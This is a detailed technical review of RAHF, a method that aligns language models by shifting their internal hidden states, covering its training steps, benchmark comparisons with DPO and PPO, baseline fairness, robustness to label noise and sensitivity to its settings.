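# RAHF, Wenhao Liu's method for aligning language models through their internal representations: limits, reception and open questions

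## What is RAHF and how does it work?

Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. It shifts the numbers that the model computes internally on the way to an answer towards the values that accompany preferred answers. Most other methods with this aim work on the model's output, making good answers more probable and bad ones less so. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAHF. The paper's final version appeared in August 2024 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Wenhao Liu and Xiaohua Wang are equal first authors, Xiaoqing Zheng is the corresponding author, and all ten authors list Fudan University in Shanghai as their affiliation.

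### The problem the authors set out to solve

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training on a large body of text gives it broad knowledge but does little to make it produce the answers people want, so its fluent reply to a question can be helpful, dull or harmful. To steer it, developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question and a label marking the better one.

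Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs to train a separate reward model that scores answers. The language model then writes answers, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts it to get higher scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

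Liu and colleagues saw problems with both reinforcement learning and reward-free fine-tuning. They considered reinforcement learning resource-intensive, sensitive to its settings and unstable in training, and it requires a reward model and a value network (which estimates future reward) on top of the language model. Reward-free fine-tuning, they argued, exposes the language model to noisy or wrong labels. For example, dull or very short answers may recur in a dataset and bias the model, but deleting them also removes any information they contain about people's preferences. In their view, a reward model protects the language model from noisy data, and they wanted to provide that protection without one.

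It is not clear that RAHF provides this protection. Its first stage fine-tunes on the same labelled pairs, so any protection has to come from later steps.

### What RAHF took from representation engineering

A language model consists of layers. LLaMA-2-7B, the main model in the RAHF experiments, has 32. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state or representation, and passes it to the next layer.

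In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed finding concepts such as honesty in a model's hidden states and changing those states to control the model. RAHF builds on one of their techniques, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA). To make a model more honest, Zou and colleagues ran a question and answer from a general instruction dataset through it twice, first with the prompt "Give a truthful answer" and then with "Give an untruthful answer". They subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first to get a contrast vector. They then trained a small add-on to the model so that, under a neutral prompt, its hidden states moved in the direction of that vector.

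The add-on is a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed in *LoRA* that one can adapt a large model without retraining its weights. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the effective weights are W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W₀.

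LoRRA's two instructions, however, produce a useful contrast only if the model already has a usable notion of truthfulness. Zou and colleagues steered chat models towards honesty, and those models had already gone through alignment training. Liu and colleagues argued that a model without such training needs explicit teaching first. They also wanted to capture human preferences, which combine many qualities, such as being helpful, truthful, harmless and interesting, whereas LoRRA handles one concept at a time. So they added a teaching stage before LoRRA and kept most of the original method.

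### Step one: teach the preference

RAHF can do this in two ways. Both start from a version of LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and use preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

RAHF-SCIT trains a single model to answer well or badly on instruction. (The letters stand for "Single Large Language Model through Contrastive Instruction Tuning".) One instruction describes a good, respectful and honest assistant and lists the virtues its answers should have. The other describes a bad assistant, which should "still answer the question and share false information when necessary". The training data match preferred answers with the good instruction and dispreferred answers with the bad one. For each answer, let P⁺ be the log-probability that the model gives it under the matching instruction and P⁻ the log-probability under the opposite instruction. The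 paper's equation 1 defines the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

L = −Σ [ P⁺ + log( exp(P⁺) / (exp(P⁺) + exp(P⁻)) ) ]

The fraction compares how probable an answer is under each of the two instructions. If the answer is equally probable under both, the fraction is 0.5 and this part of the loss is 0.69. If it is three times as probable under the matching instruction, the fraction rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. Training therefore pushes the model to respond differently to the two instructions. The standalone P⁺ at the front is an ordinary supervised term, which rewards the model for making the answer probable under its matching instruction.

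The appendix on experimental details differs from equation 1. Liu and colleagues say there that for RAHF-SCIT they "omitted the supervised training loss", which most naturally means that they dropped the lone P⁺ and trained only on the contrast. The loss then depends only on the gap between P⁺ and P⁻, so the model can widen the gap by making an answer less probable under the wrong instruction, without making it more probable under the right one. This may do no harm in a model meant to supply contrasts, but anyone reimplementing RAHF-SCIT from equation 1 alone would train on a different objective. Liu and colleagues also reused the settings of hindsight instruction relabelling, the baseline from which they took the contrastive training, including label smoothing and two small penalty coefficients that equation 1 leaves out.

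RAHF-Dual is simpler. It fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the preferred answers and another on the dispreferred answers. Both use plain maximum likelihood, which means training the model to make the given answers as probable as possible. The authors call the two copies "a good guy and a bad guy". The training needs no special instructions, because the copies learn the difference from the answers alone.

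In either version, the models from this step serve as teachers for the final model. In effect, RAHF replaces the reward model with one or two of these teachers.

### Step two: subtract the hidden states

Next the authors take a question and an answer and run the same text under the two conditions. In RAHF-SCIT a single teacher reads it twice, once after the good instruction and once after the bad one. In RAHF-Dual the preferred model reads it with the good instruction and the dispreferred model reads it with the bad one. At each target layer *l* they record the hidden state of every token, written A, and subtract:

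v = A(preferred condition) − A(dispreferred condition)

The result v is the difference vector. Both sides use the same answer because different answers would vary in length and wording, and the subtraction would pick up those variations along with the preference. With identical text, each token of the answer under one condition lines up with the same token under the other. Since the instructions differ in length, Liu and colleagues pad the prompt on the left and the answer on the right to keep the positions aligned.

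The two separately trained models in RAHF-Dual may come to encode the same text somewhat differently for reasons unrelated to preference, and subtraction does not separate these differences from the preference signal. RAHF-SCIT avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a misalignment may explain why RAHF-Dual trails RAHF-SCIT on some tests.

### Step three: train the final model

The last step goes back to the base model and attaches a LoRA adapter to it. Training pushes the hidden states of the adapted model towards a target, namely the base model's own hidden state plus a multiple of the difference vector. Equation 6 of the paper reads, in slightly simplified notation:

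L = ‖ A(base with LoRA) − ( A(base) + αv ) ‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. The intervention strength α sets how far to push. Liu and colleagues chose α = 5, an adapter of rank 8, and every second layer between the 10th and the 20th as target layers. Zou and colleagues had used the same values to control honesty in a model of the same size. A later section covers how much the results depend on α and on the layers.

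A toy case with hidden states of only two numbers makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that for some token the base model computes (1.0, 0.5), the preferred condition gives (1.2, 0.4) and the dispreferred condition gives (0.9, 0.6). Then:

- the difference vector is (1.2 − 0.9, 0.4 − 0.6) = (0.3, −0.2)
- multiplied by 5, it becomes (1.5, −1.0)
- added to the base state, it gives a target of (2.5, −0.5)

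A new LoRA adapter adds nothing because its B matrix starts at zero, so the adapted model starts at (1.0, 0.5), with an error of about 1.80. If training moves it to (2.0, −0.2), the error falls to 0.58.

The target lies well beyond the preferred state. The preferred state, (1.2, 0.4), is 0.22 from the base state, and the target is about eight times as far away. RAHF therefore trains the final model to exaggerate the difference between the preferred and dispreferred conditions rather than to imitate the preferred teacher. Liu and colleagues describe this as learning an "even better direction" from the good one and the bad one. To illustrate this, they plotted hidden states from the 22nd layer with t-SNE, a technique for representing long lists of numbers as points on a flat picture, and the RAHF-Dual model's states shifted the way they hoped. This is weak support, since t-SNE mainly preserves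 which points are neighbours and can distort directions and distances.

The two versions differ in how long they train and how much of each answer they use. RAHF-SCIT trains for 500 steps and uses up to 512 tokens. RAHF-Dual trains for 2,500 smaller steps and uses only the first 64 tokens of the answer, because Liu and colleagues found that the instruction's influence fades in later tokens and that including them hurt performance.

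### Why the difference is not a fixed steering vector

In RAHF, the difference vector v varies with the example and the token. This distinguishes it from the steering vectors used in other work on controlling models through their hidden states, which are fixed directions added to the representations whatever the input. The token in the toy case had a difference of (0.3, −0.2), but the next one might have (−0.1, 0.4), and its target would then lie in a different direction. The adapter's weights stay fixed after training, but the change they make to a hidden state depends on the input they multiply.

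Zou and colleagues had evidence that this flexibility helps. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model scored 31.0% without intervention and 34.1% with a fixed vector. Contrast vectors computed for each input raised the score to 47.9%, but answering took more than three times as much computation. LoRRA, which trains an adapter to approximate those contrasts, reached 42.3% with almost no extra computation. RAHF makes the same compromise. It needs the teachers and the subtraction only during training, and the finished model is the base model with its adapter.

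### The limits the authors state

One of the two limitations Liu and colleagues name is that they tested RAHF only on models with 7 billion parameters (LLaMA-2-7B and, in an appendix, Mistral-7B). They leave larger models to future work. This is a serious gap, because a model's abilities change with its size and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the same layers or α would suit a larger one.

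The other limitation is that the LoRA adapter adds parameters to the model. Liu and colleagues call the extra computation minimal but would prefer to build the difference vector directly into the original model. In practice the drawback is mild because, as Hu and colleagues pointed out, BA has the same shape as W₀, so a developer can add the two once, store the sum and discard the adapter. The merged model has as many parameters as the original and runs at the same speed. Merging is awkward mainly when one machine has to serve several adapters in the same batch of requests, and in that case the developer can leave them unmerged and accept a small delay.

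The alternative that Liu and colleagues would prefer looks harder than the problem it is meant to solve, because the difference vector changes from token to token, so there is no single vector to build into the model. A developer could average the differences, which would turn RAHF into ordinary steering with a fixed vector, or recompute them for every question, which would require running the teachers each time the model answers.

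## Does RAHF show that alignment can do without a reward model?

RAHF's results show that it can match or beat DPO on a model with 7 billion parameters without a separate reward model. They are much weaker evidence against RLHF, because the PPO model in the comparison did suspiciously badly. Whether RAHF does without a reward at all is also debatable, since its teachers effectively contain one.

### The results on LLaMA-2-7B

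Liu and colleagues compared the two versions of RAHF with four other methods on three measures. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of answers GPT-4 prefers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gives marks out of 10 for answers to 80 two-turn questions. The third measure is the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, which are scored without a judge model.

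| Method | AlpacaEval (% wins) | Six-benchmark average | MT-Bench (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 57.27 | 5.506 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 56.58 | 5.736 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 56.50 | 5.678 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 73.48 | 55.94 | 4.772 |
| Hindsight instruction relabelling | 61.81 | 55.39 | 4.541 |
| PPO | 44.69 | 56.22 | 4.784 |

RAHF's clearest win over DPO is on AlpacaEval. The six-benchmark averages are close, and about 70% of RAHF-SCIT's gain over the base model's average of 54.94 comes from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 42.71 to 52.34. On MT-Bench, RAHF-Dual beat DPO by 0.06 of a point and RAHF-SCIT lost to it by 0.17. Liu and colleagues write that RAHF had the highest average on MT-Bench, but this is true only of RAHF-Dual.

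One MT-Bench figure in the paper is a misprint. The paper reports a first-turn average of 6.013 for fine-tuning on preferred answers, which would put that method above RAHF-SCIT (5.925), but the eight category scores in the same row average 5.156. The final score of 4.772 is consistent with the lower average.

Liu and colleagues also asked six volunteers to compare 100 dialogues each. Against DPO, RAHF-SCIT won 41% of the comparisons, tied 38% and lost 21%. RAHF-Dual won 35%, tied 43% and lost 22%. The paper has no significance test for these figures, so the following calculation is not the authors' own. Six volunteers with 100 dialogues each make 600 judgments, which would be 100 for each of the six pairings (two versions of RAHF against three baselines). On that assumption, a sign test, which drops the ties and asks how far the rest depart from a coin toss, gives:

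- RAHF-SCIT against DPO: z = (41 − 21) / √62 ≈ 2.5
- RAHF-Dual against DPO: z = (35 − 22) / √57 ≈ 1.7

By chance alone, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, so RAHF-SCIT's lead is probably real, but RAHF-Dual's could be luck. The test assumes the judgments are independent, so it would overstate the evidence if one volunteer had judged a whole pairing.

### Was the PPO baseline any good?

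The volunteers preferred each version of RAHF to PPO in 88% of comparisons, and RAHF-SCIT lost only 1%. This result is less decisive than it looks, because PPO also did badly against the simplest baseline, plain fine-tuning on preferred answers, which involves no comparison between answers. PPO scored 29 points below it on AlpacaEval. The PPO model was not broken, since it matched plain fine-tuning on MT-Bench and slightly beat it on the six benchmarks, but it had evidently not learned to write the kind of answer that the judges liked.

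Different starting points may explain much of this. Liu and colleagues state that every method began from the same base model, but they write in their appendix that DPO used the preferred model from RAHF-Dual as its reference, the model against which DPO measures change. Developers normally start DPO training from the reference too. If Liu and colleagues did so, DPO started from a model that had already been trained on UltraFeedback's preferred answers and probably scored about 73% on AlpacaEval, and DPO itself added about ten points. PPO started without that training. The comparison between RAHF and DPO is also slightly uneven, because RAHF's last stage used a part of UltraFeedback that was not used to train DPO.

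Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much the starting model affects the results of DPO and PPO. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. When they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers, the share of safe answers after DPO rose from 55.4% to 71.8%. With PPO, that share was already 99.5%, but the helpfulness score rose from 1.69 to 4.47. Both methods therefore do worse when the starting model is poorly matched.

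PPO's settings may also have weakened the RLHF results. RLHF normally penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities to measure the distance. Liu and colleagues set the weight of this penalty to 0.2. In an earlier version of the paper, with a different base model and different preference data, they set it to 0.01 and described RAHF's results as only "comparable to RLHF". Too much else changed between the versions to attribute the difference to the penalty alone, but Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that tuning this weight is important for performance.

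The small batch size of 64 is a less likely explanation. Xu and colleagues' untuned PPO also used batches of 64 and was built on the same software, DeepSpeed-Chat. On dialogues with LLaMA-2-7B, it still raised the average score, measured by an independent reward model, from 0.532 to 0.706, and all their tuning added only 0.012 more. Untuned PPO did much worse in programming, where it lowered the pass rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%.

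A fair test would start PPO from the preferred model and tune the penalty. Until someone runs that test, we know only that RAHF beat one PPO model trained from a poor starting point.

### How PPO and DPO compare elsewhere

Other researchers who tuned PPO found that it outperformed DPO. Using LLaMA-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogues, Xu and colleagues measured a reward of 0.718 for PPO and 0.611 for DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%. The gap was far larger on competitive programming problems, where a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO and none after DPO.

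Ivison and colleagues found a smaller difference. They trained 13-billion-parameter models based on LLaMA-2 on five datasets, using the same data for both methods, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. Training on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for RAHF, raised the average score from 56.8 to 62.2 with PPO and to 61.0 with DPO. The choice of dataset mattered more than the algorithm, as DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across datasets. These results differ sharply from those in the RAHF paper, where PPO trails DPO by 39 points on AlpacaEval.

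Xu and colleagues use a toy case to show one way DPO can go wrong. There are three possible answers, and the starting model gives the third a probability of zero. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers, so DPO can reach its minimum with a model that gives the first answer 10%, the second 0% and the third 90%. PPO cannot produce that model, because its KL penalty rules out answers that the starting model never gives.

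More recent work has tried to separate the benefit of a reward model from the benefit of fresh answers. Plain DPO has neither, since it learns from a fixed set of pairs. In iterative DPO, developers first train an explicit preference model on the pairs. They then repeat a cycle in which the language model writes new answers, the preference model labels them, and the language model is trained on the result. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods using the same initial data and a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Iterative DPO had an average win rate of 72.7%, against 63.3% for plain DPO. The paper also tested DP3O, which keeps the explicit preference model but drops the new answers, and trains the language model on the preference model's probabilities alongside the original labels. Its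 average win rate was 68.0%, halfway between the other two.

The advantage is smaller on larger models and standard tests. With Mistral-7B, DP3O had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and the two methods tied on MT-Bench. An explicit reward model also depends on the quality of its labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO performed far worse than plain DPO.

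The other half of the gap presumably comes from the fresh answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls plain DPO's fixed dataset a major drawback, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents theorems that separate online from offline methods by how well the data cover the possible answers. RAHF is offline, like DPO, because its final model trains on existing text and gets no feedback on its own answers.

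### What "reward-free" means

RAHF has no separate network that outputs a score, but the disagreement between its teachers serves the same purpose. The argument for this, given below, is an interpretation that Liu and colleagues do not make.

Take RAHF-Dual and write π_h for the preferred model and π_l for the dispreferred one. For a question x and an answer y, define:

r(x, y) = log π_h(y | x) − log π_l(y | x)

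The score is high when the preferred model gives the answer a higher probability than the dispreferred model does. Suppose, as an idealization, that both answers in every pair come independently from the same pool. If answer y has frequency μ in that pool and beats a random rival with probability q, it is the winner of a pair with frequency 2μq and the loser with frequency 2μ(1 − q). If the two models learned these frequencies perfectly, μ would cancel and the score would be r = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds that y wins. An answer that beats three rivals in four would score log 3, or about 1.1, and one that wins half the time would score 0.

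RAHF-SCIT comes even closer to training a reward model. Here r is the answer's log-probability under the good instruction minus its log-probability under the bad one. The contrastive part of the loss is −log σ(r) for a preferred answer and −log σ(−r) for a dispreferred one, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the standard loss for a classifier that separates good answers from bad, with r as its score.

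RLHF would use such a score by looking for the model π that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

where E[r] is the average reward of the model's answers and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The solution, which Xu and colleagues use in their analysis of DPO, is proportional to π_base · exp(r/β). Setting β = 1/α gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(α r(x, y)) = π_base(y | x) · (π_h(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^α

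To check that this is the optimum, let Z be the normalizing constant of π*. The objective equals (1/α)(log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, so π = π* maximizes the objective.

So multiplying the base model's probabilities by the teachers' ratio raised to the power α gives exactly the model that ideal RLHF would produce with r as the reward and a penalty of weight 1/α. RAHF uses α = 5, which makes the weight 0.2. If the base model gave the two answers in the example above equal probability, the new model would make the better one 3⁵ = 243 times as probable as the other.

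RAHF resembles this formula only loosely. It adds α times a difference to the hidden states in the middle of the network, whereas the formula adds α times a difference to log-probabilities. The later layers transform the shifted states nonlinearly, so the shift need not multiply an answer's probability by any particular power of the ratio. RAHF's loss also weights errors in all directions of the hidden state equally, even directions that barely affect the output. Its last stage has no KL penalty. The ideal model π* would never give an answer that the base model rules out, and neither would PPO in the toy case, but RAHF has no such guarantee.

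An ablation in the RAHF paper fits the view that the teachers serve the function of a reward model. LoRRA, which lacks the teaching stage, had a final MT-Bench score of 4.407, lower than that of even plain fine-tuning on preferred answers.

If the teachers are an implicit reward model, they may share the weaknesses of one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models, which compute rewards from a language model's token probabilities, with explicit ones, which compute them from its hidden states through an added linear layer. Even with the same data, loss and underlying model, the implicit kind tends to generalise worse, mainly because it relies more on superficial cues in the tokens. RAHF may not inherit this problem, because its teachers learn through token probabilities but pass on a difference between hidden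 states, which an explicit reward model also takes as input.

### Later methods and the return of the reward model

Several later methods that edit hidden states use an explicit reward again. RE-Control (2024), for example, trains a small three-layer network, called a value function, to predict from a hidden state the score that an external reward model will give the finished answer (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, *Pref-CTRL*, 2026). During generation, it repeatedly adjusts the hidden state in the direction that raises the predicted score, leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

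Ashrafi and colleagues' own method, Pref-CTRL, still uses an external reward model but adds two terms to the value function's training. One pushes the values of preferred and rejected answers apart, and the other keeps the value of the model's own answer close to that of the preferred one. Pref-CTRL mostly improved on RE-Control by a point or two, but DPO still beat it in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and judge. For example, with Vicuna-7B on Anthropic's dialogues and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DPO won 81.2% of comparisons with the human-preferred answers, Pref-CTRL 74.6% and RE-Control 73.3%.

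Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, use a value function to steer the hidden state towards a chosen score, such as high helpfulness with moderate complexity, instead of the highest possible one. RAHF has no such control, since its α is fixed during training and applies to all the qualities in the preference data at once. But their method still gets its scores from an external reward model.

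*PALC* (Lee and In, 2026) uses no reward model and edits logits instead of hidden states. Logits are the raw scores that a model assigns to each possible next token before they become probabilities. Lee and In argue that hidden states entangle many concepts, whereas each logit belongs to a single token. They report that PALC outperforms most methods that work during generation and runs at close to the base model's speed. Adding a multiple of the teachers' difference would also come closest to the formula for π* if it were done at the logits, although normalising token by token is not quite the same as normalising over whole answers.

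### Is RAHF cheaper?

Liu and colleagues call RAHF computationally efficient and say that it aligns models at a lower cost, but they give no timings. Counting the training runs in their experiments, after the base model that all the methods share, gives a rough idea:

| Method | Runs | What each run trains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 1 | final model |
| DPO | 2 | preferred model, final adapter |
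| RAHF-SCIT | 2 | teacher, final adapter |
| PPO | 2 | reward model, final model (with a value network) |
| RAHF-Dual | 3 | preferred teacher, dispreferred teacher, final adapter |

The claim is plausible when RAHF is compared with PPO, even though RAHF needs at least as many runs. PPO has to generate new answers throughout training, which Ivison and colleagues describe as usually slow, and it trains a value network alongside the language model. RAHF's last stage generates no text and processes only 8,000 existing examples for RAHF-SCIT and 20,000 for RAHF-Dual, counting any repeats. However, each example must pass through the teachers twice and through the base model with and without its adapter.

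The same case cannot be made against DPO, because RAHF-Dual would probably take longer. Once the preferred model exists, DPO needs one more training run, while RAHF-Dual has to train a second teacher and then the adapter. Timings from the DP3O experiments suggest how much time an extra model can add. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Zhang, Zhou and Cai needed 0.92 hours for DPO, 1.55 for DP3O with its additional preference model, and 2.67 for iterative DPO.

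## How much does RAHF depend on its data, its layers and its settings?

RAHF's lead over DPO on LLaMA-2-7B depends heavily on the intervention strength and the choice of target layers. Liu and colleagues tried three strengths and three groups of layers, and RAHF beat DPO on AlpacaEval only with the middle strength and the middle layers. RAHF also did well on a second model, Mistral-7B. They did not test how well RAHF works with wrong labels, although handling such labels was one of their reasons for developing it.

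### Does RAHF cope with wrong labels?

Wrong labels affect RAHF only through its teachers. The difference vector comes from a single text, so that text's label has no effect at that step. The final model therefore trains on what the teachers learned from all the labels together, rather than on any individual wrong label. This is the best argument that RAHF protects the model from wrong labels, but the quality of the teachers limits that protection.

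A simplified case, which does not come from the RAHF paper, shows how much depends on the kind of error. Suppose that the hidden states of preferred answers average m⁺ and those of dispreferred answers average m⁻, so the true difference is d = m⁺ − m⁻. Now flip a share e of the labels at random. The answers labelled "preferred" then average (1 − e)m⁺ + em⁻, and the others average em⁺ + (1 − e)m⁻. Subtracting gives:

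(1 − 2e)(m⁺ − m⁻) = (1 − 2e)d

With 20% of the labels flipped, the difference keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.6 of its original length. Using α = 5 then has the same effect as α = 3 with clean labels, and a developer could compensate by raising α to about 8.3.

Systematic errors are worse. Suppose 20% of the pairs reflect a preference for something else, such as length, and the difference w for those pairs is as long as d and at right angles to it. The average is 0.8d + 0.2w, which points about 14 degrees away from d. If w is three times as long as d, the angle grows to about 37 degrees. Raising α does not help, because it magnifies w as much as d. The dull or very short answers that worried Liu and colleagues could easily produce this kind of error.

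Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, found much the same in real models. They steered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters towards six behaviours, such as power-seeking, by adding the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of answers. Swapping the labels of some pairs shortened this steering vector but barely changed its direction, and steering became clearly worse only when they swapped more than about 20% of the pairs. They concluded that such errors have almost no effect if the developer can retune the steering strength. When they replaced pairs with examples of another behaviour, the vector changed direction, and the model could pick up that behaviour as well.

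RAHF's teachers are trained networks rather than averages, so these results are only a guide. The idealized teachers of the previous section score an answer by the log-odds that it beats a random rival. For them, randomly flipping labels never changes the ranking of answers as long as e, the fraction flipped, is below one half. But it shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones, and raising α cannot fully correct this. With 20% of the labels flipped, the score of an answer that wins 55% of the time falls to 60% of its original value, while the score of one that wins 95% of the time falls to 41%.

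The RAHF experiments also used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which cleaning the labels brings little benefit. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, cleaned it in 13 ways before training Llama-3-8B on it with DPO. Only three raised the average score that a reward model gave the answers, and the best raised it from 4.11 to 4.25. On Anthropic's dialogues, the best cleaning method raised it from 6.00 to 7.29. If the errors in UltraFeedback do DPO little harm, beating DPO there is weak evidence that RAHF resists noise. A better test would be to flip a fifth of the labels, retrain with both methods and see which one's performance drops more.

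### Whose preferences does RAHF learn?

GPT-4 produced the preference labels in these experiments, despite the "human feedback" in RAHF's name. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a common version of the dataset, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and a random choice from the other three becomes the dispreferred one. The only human contributions to the RAHF experiments were the Anthropic dialogues used to train the base model and the comparisons of the results by six volunteers.

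GPT-4 is a reasonable stand-in for a single human judge. On 400 pairs of answers, Cui and colleagues found that it agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the judges agreed with each other. It agreed with the majority of three judges 68.6% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time, since the judges could also declare a tie. However, they warn that language models can be biased towards certain answer positions, lengths and styles. RAHF would amplify these systematic errors along with the real preferences.

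AlpacaEval and MT-Bench also use GPT-4 as the judge, so a model can score well on them by learning GPT-4's preferences, including its biases. This could favour whichever method exaggerates those preferences more, though it does not obviously favour RAHF over DPO, which was also trained on GPT-4's labels. The main check on this is the volunteers' judgments, which also favoured RAHF-SCIT over DPO. Such a check matters because human and GPT-4 judgments can differ considerably on particular tests. When Cui and colleagues evaluated a model they had trained with UltraFeedback, GPT-4 and human judges gave it similar average win rates (67.3% and 64.3%). But on questions from the UltraChat dataset, GPT-4 gave it 61.0% and the humans only 46.3%, while on those from Evol-Instruct the humans gave it the higher win rate.

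The dataset may also have affected the TruthfulQA result, which accounts for most of RAHF-SCIT's gain on the six benchmarks. Cui and colleagues included all of TruthfulQA's questions in UltraFeedback's instructions. Liu and colleagues used a "cleaned" edition and do not say whether it still contained those questions. If it did, the overlap could have raised the score of every method trained on the data, which would cast more doubt on RAHF's gain over the base model than on its lead over DPO.

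### How much does the teaching stage add?

LoRRA's low MT-Bench score (4.407) suggests that RAHF needs its teaching stage. In the same ablation, LoRRA-Pref, which learns only from the preferred answers, scored 5.219, compared with 5.506 for RAHF-SCIT and 5.736 for RAHF-Dual.

About 60% of RAHF-Dual's gain over LoRRA did not require dispreferred answers. Contrasting good and bad answers added about half a point for RAHF-Dual and 0.3 for RAHF-SCIT. On the second turn of the dialogues, RAHF-SCIT led LoRRA-Pref by only 0.1. The test had just 80 questions, so these small gaps could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of more than a point between LoRRA and either version of RAHF.

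### Which layers work?

Besides the middle layers of the main experiments, Liu and colleagues tried an earlier and a later group, with these results on AlpacaEval:

| Target layers | RAHF-Dual (% wins) | RAHF-SCIT (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | 58.32 | 62.40 |
| 10 to 20 | 86.98 | 87.44 |
| 20 to 30 | 26.93 | 76.25 |

For comparison, DPO had a win rate of 83.68% and plain fine-tuning on preferred answers had 73.48%. With the late layers, RAHF-Dual did worse than every baseline, including the weak PPO model.

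Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers cannot yet represent the whole text and that the last layers are too specialized. They give two reasons for RAHF-Dual's collapse. First, the differences between hidden states grow with depth, so the same α disturbs late layers more. Second, the mismatch between RAHF-Dual's two teachers adds to the disturbance. The first reason applies to both versions, so it cannot by itself explain why RAHF-Dual lost 60 points and RAHF-SCIT only 11. The second might, but Liu and colleagues tested neither. If the late layers fail because α is too large there, reducing it should restore much of the score.

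Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* and note that many concepts are easiest to steer in a model's middle layers, which RAHF also favours. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) links steering success to how strongly a model reacts to disturbances at a given layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, steering had almost no effect at layers where this sensitivity was high. A developer moving RAHF to a new model would therefore need to search for suitable layers rather than reuse layers 10 to 20.

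### How strong should the intervention be?

The results for α have a similar peak in the middle, at least on AlpacaEval:

| α | AlpacaEval, Dual | AlpacaEval, SCIT | Six-benchmark average, Dual | Six-benchmark average, SCIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.74 | 70.28 | 56.10 | 55.78 |
| 5 | 86.98 | 87.44 | 56.58 | 57.27 |
| 10 | 70.67 | 67.50 | 55.65 | 57.72 |

RAHF beats DPO only at α = 5. At the other two values, it does no better than plain fine-tuning on preferred answers, except that RAHF-Dual leads by a quarter of a point at α = 1. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so falls of 13 to 20 points are far too large to be sampling error. In the simplified case above, if 40% of the labels were wrong, setting α to 5 would have the same effect as setting it to 1 with correct labels.

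Liu and colleagues took α and the layers from Zou and colleagues instead of searching for the best AlpacaEval score, and it is encouraging that settings chosen for honesty worked for general preferences. But three values of α are too few to show how precisely it must be set. RAHF might do equally well anywhere from 3 to 8, or it might need a value close to 5.

As α increased, RAHF-SCIT's average on the six benchmarks kept rising, to 57.72 at α = 10, while its AlpacaEval score fell by 20 points. A developer who tuned α on the benchmarks would therefore have chosen the setting with the worst AlpacaEval score. Liu and colleagues expected performance to rise and then fall, and they write that both AlpacaEval and the benchmarks confirmed this, but RAHF-SCIT's benchmark average did not fall.

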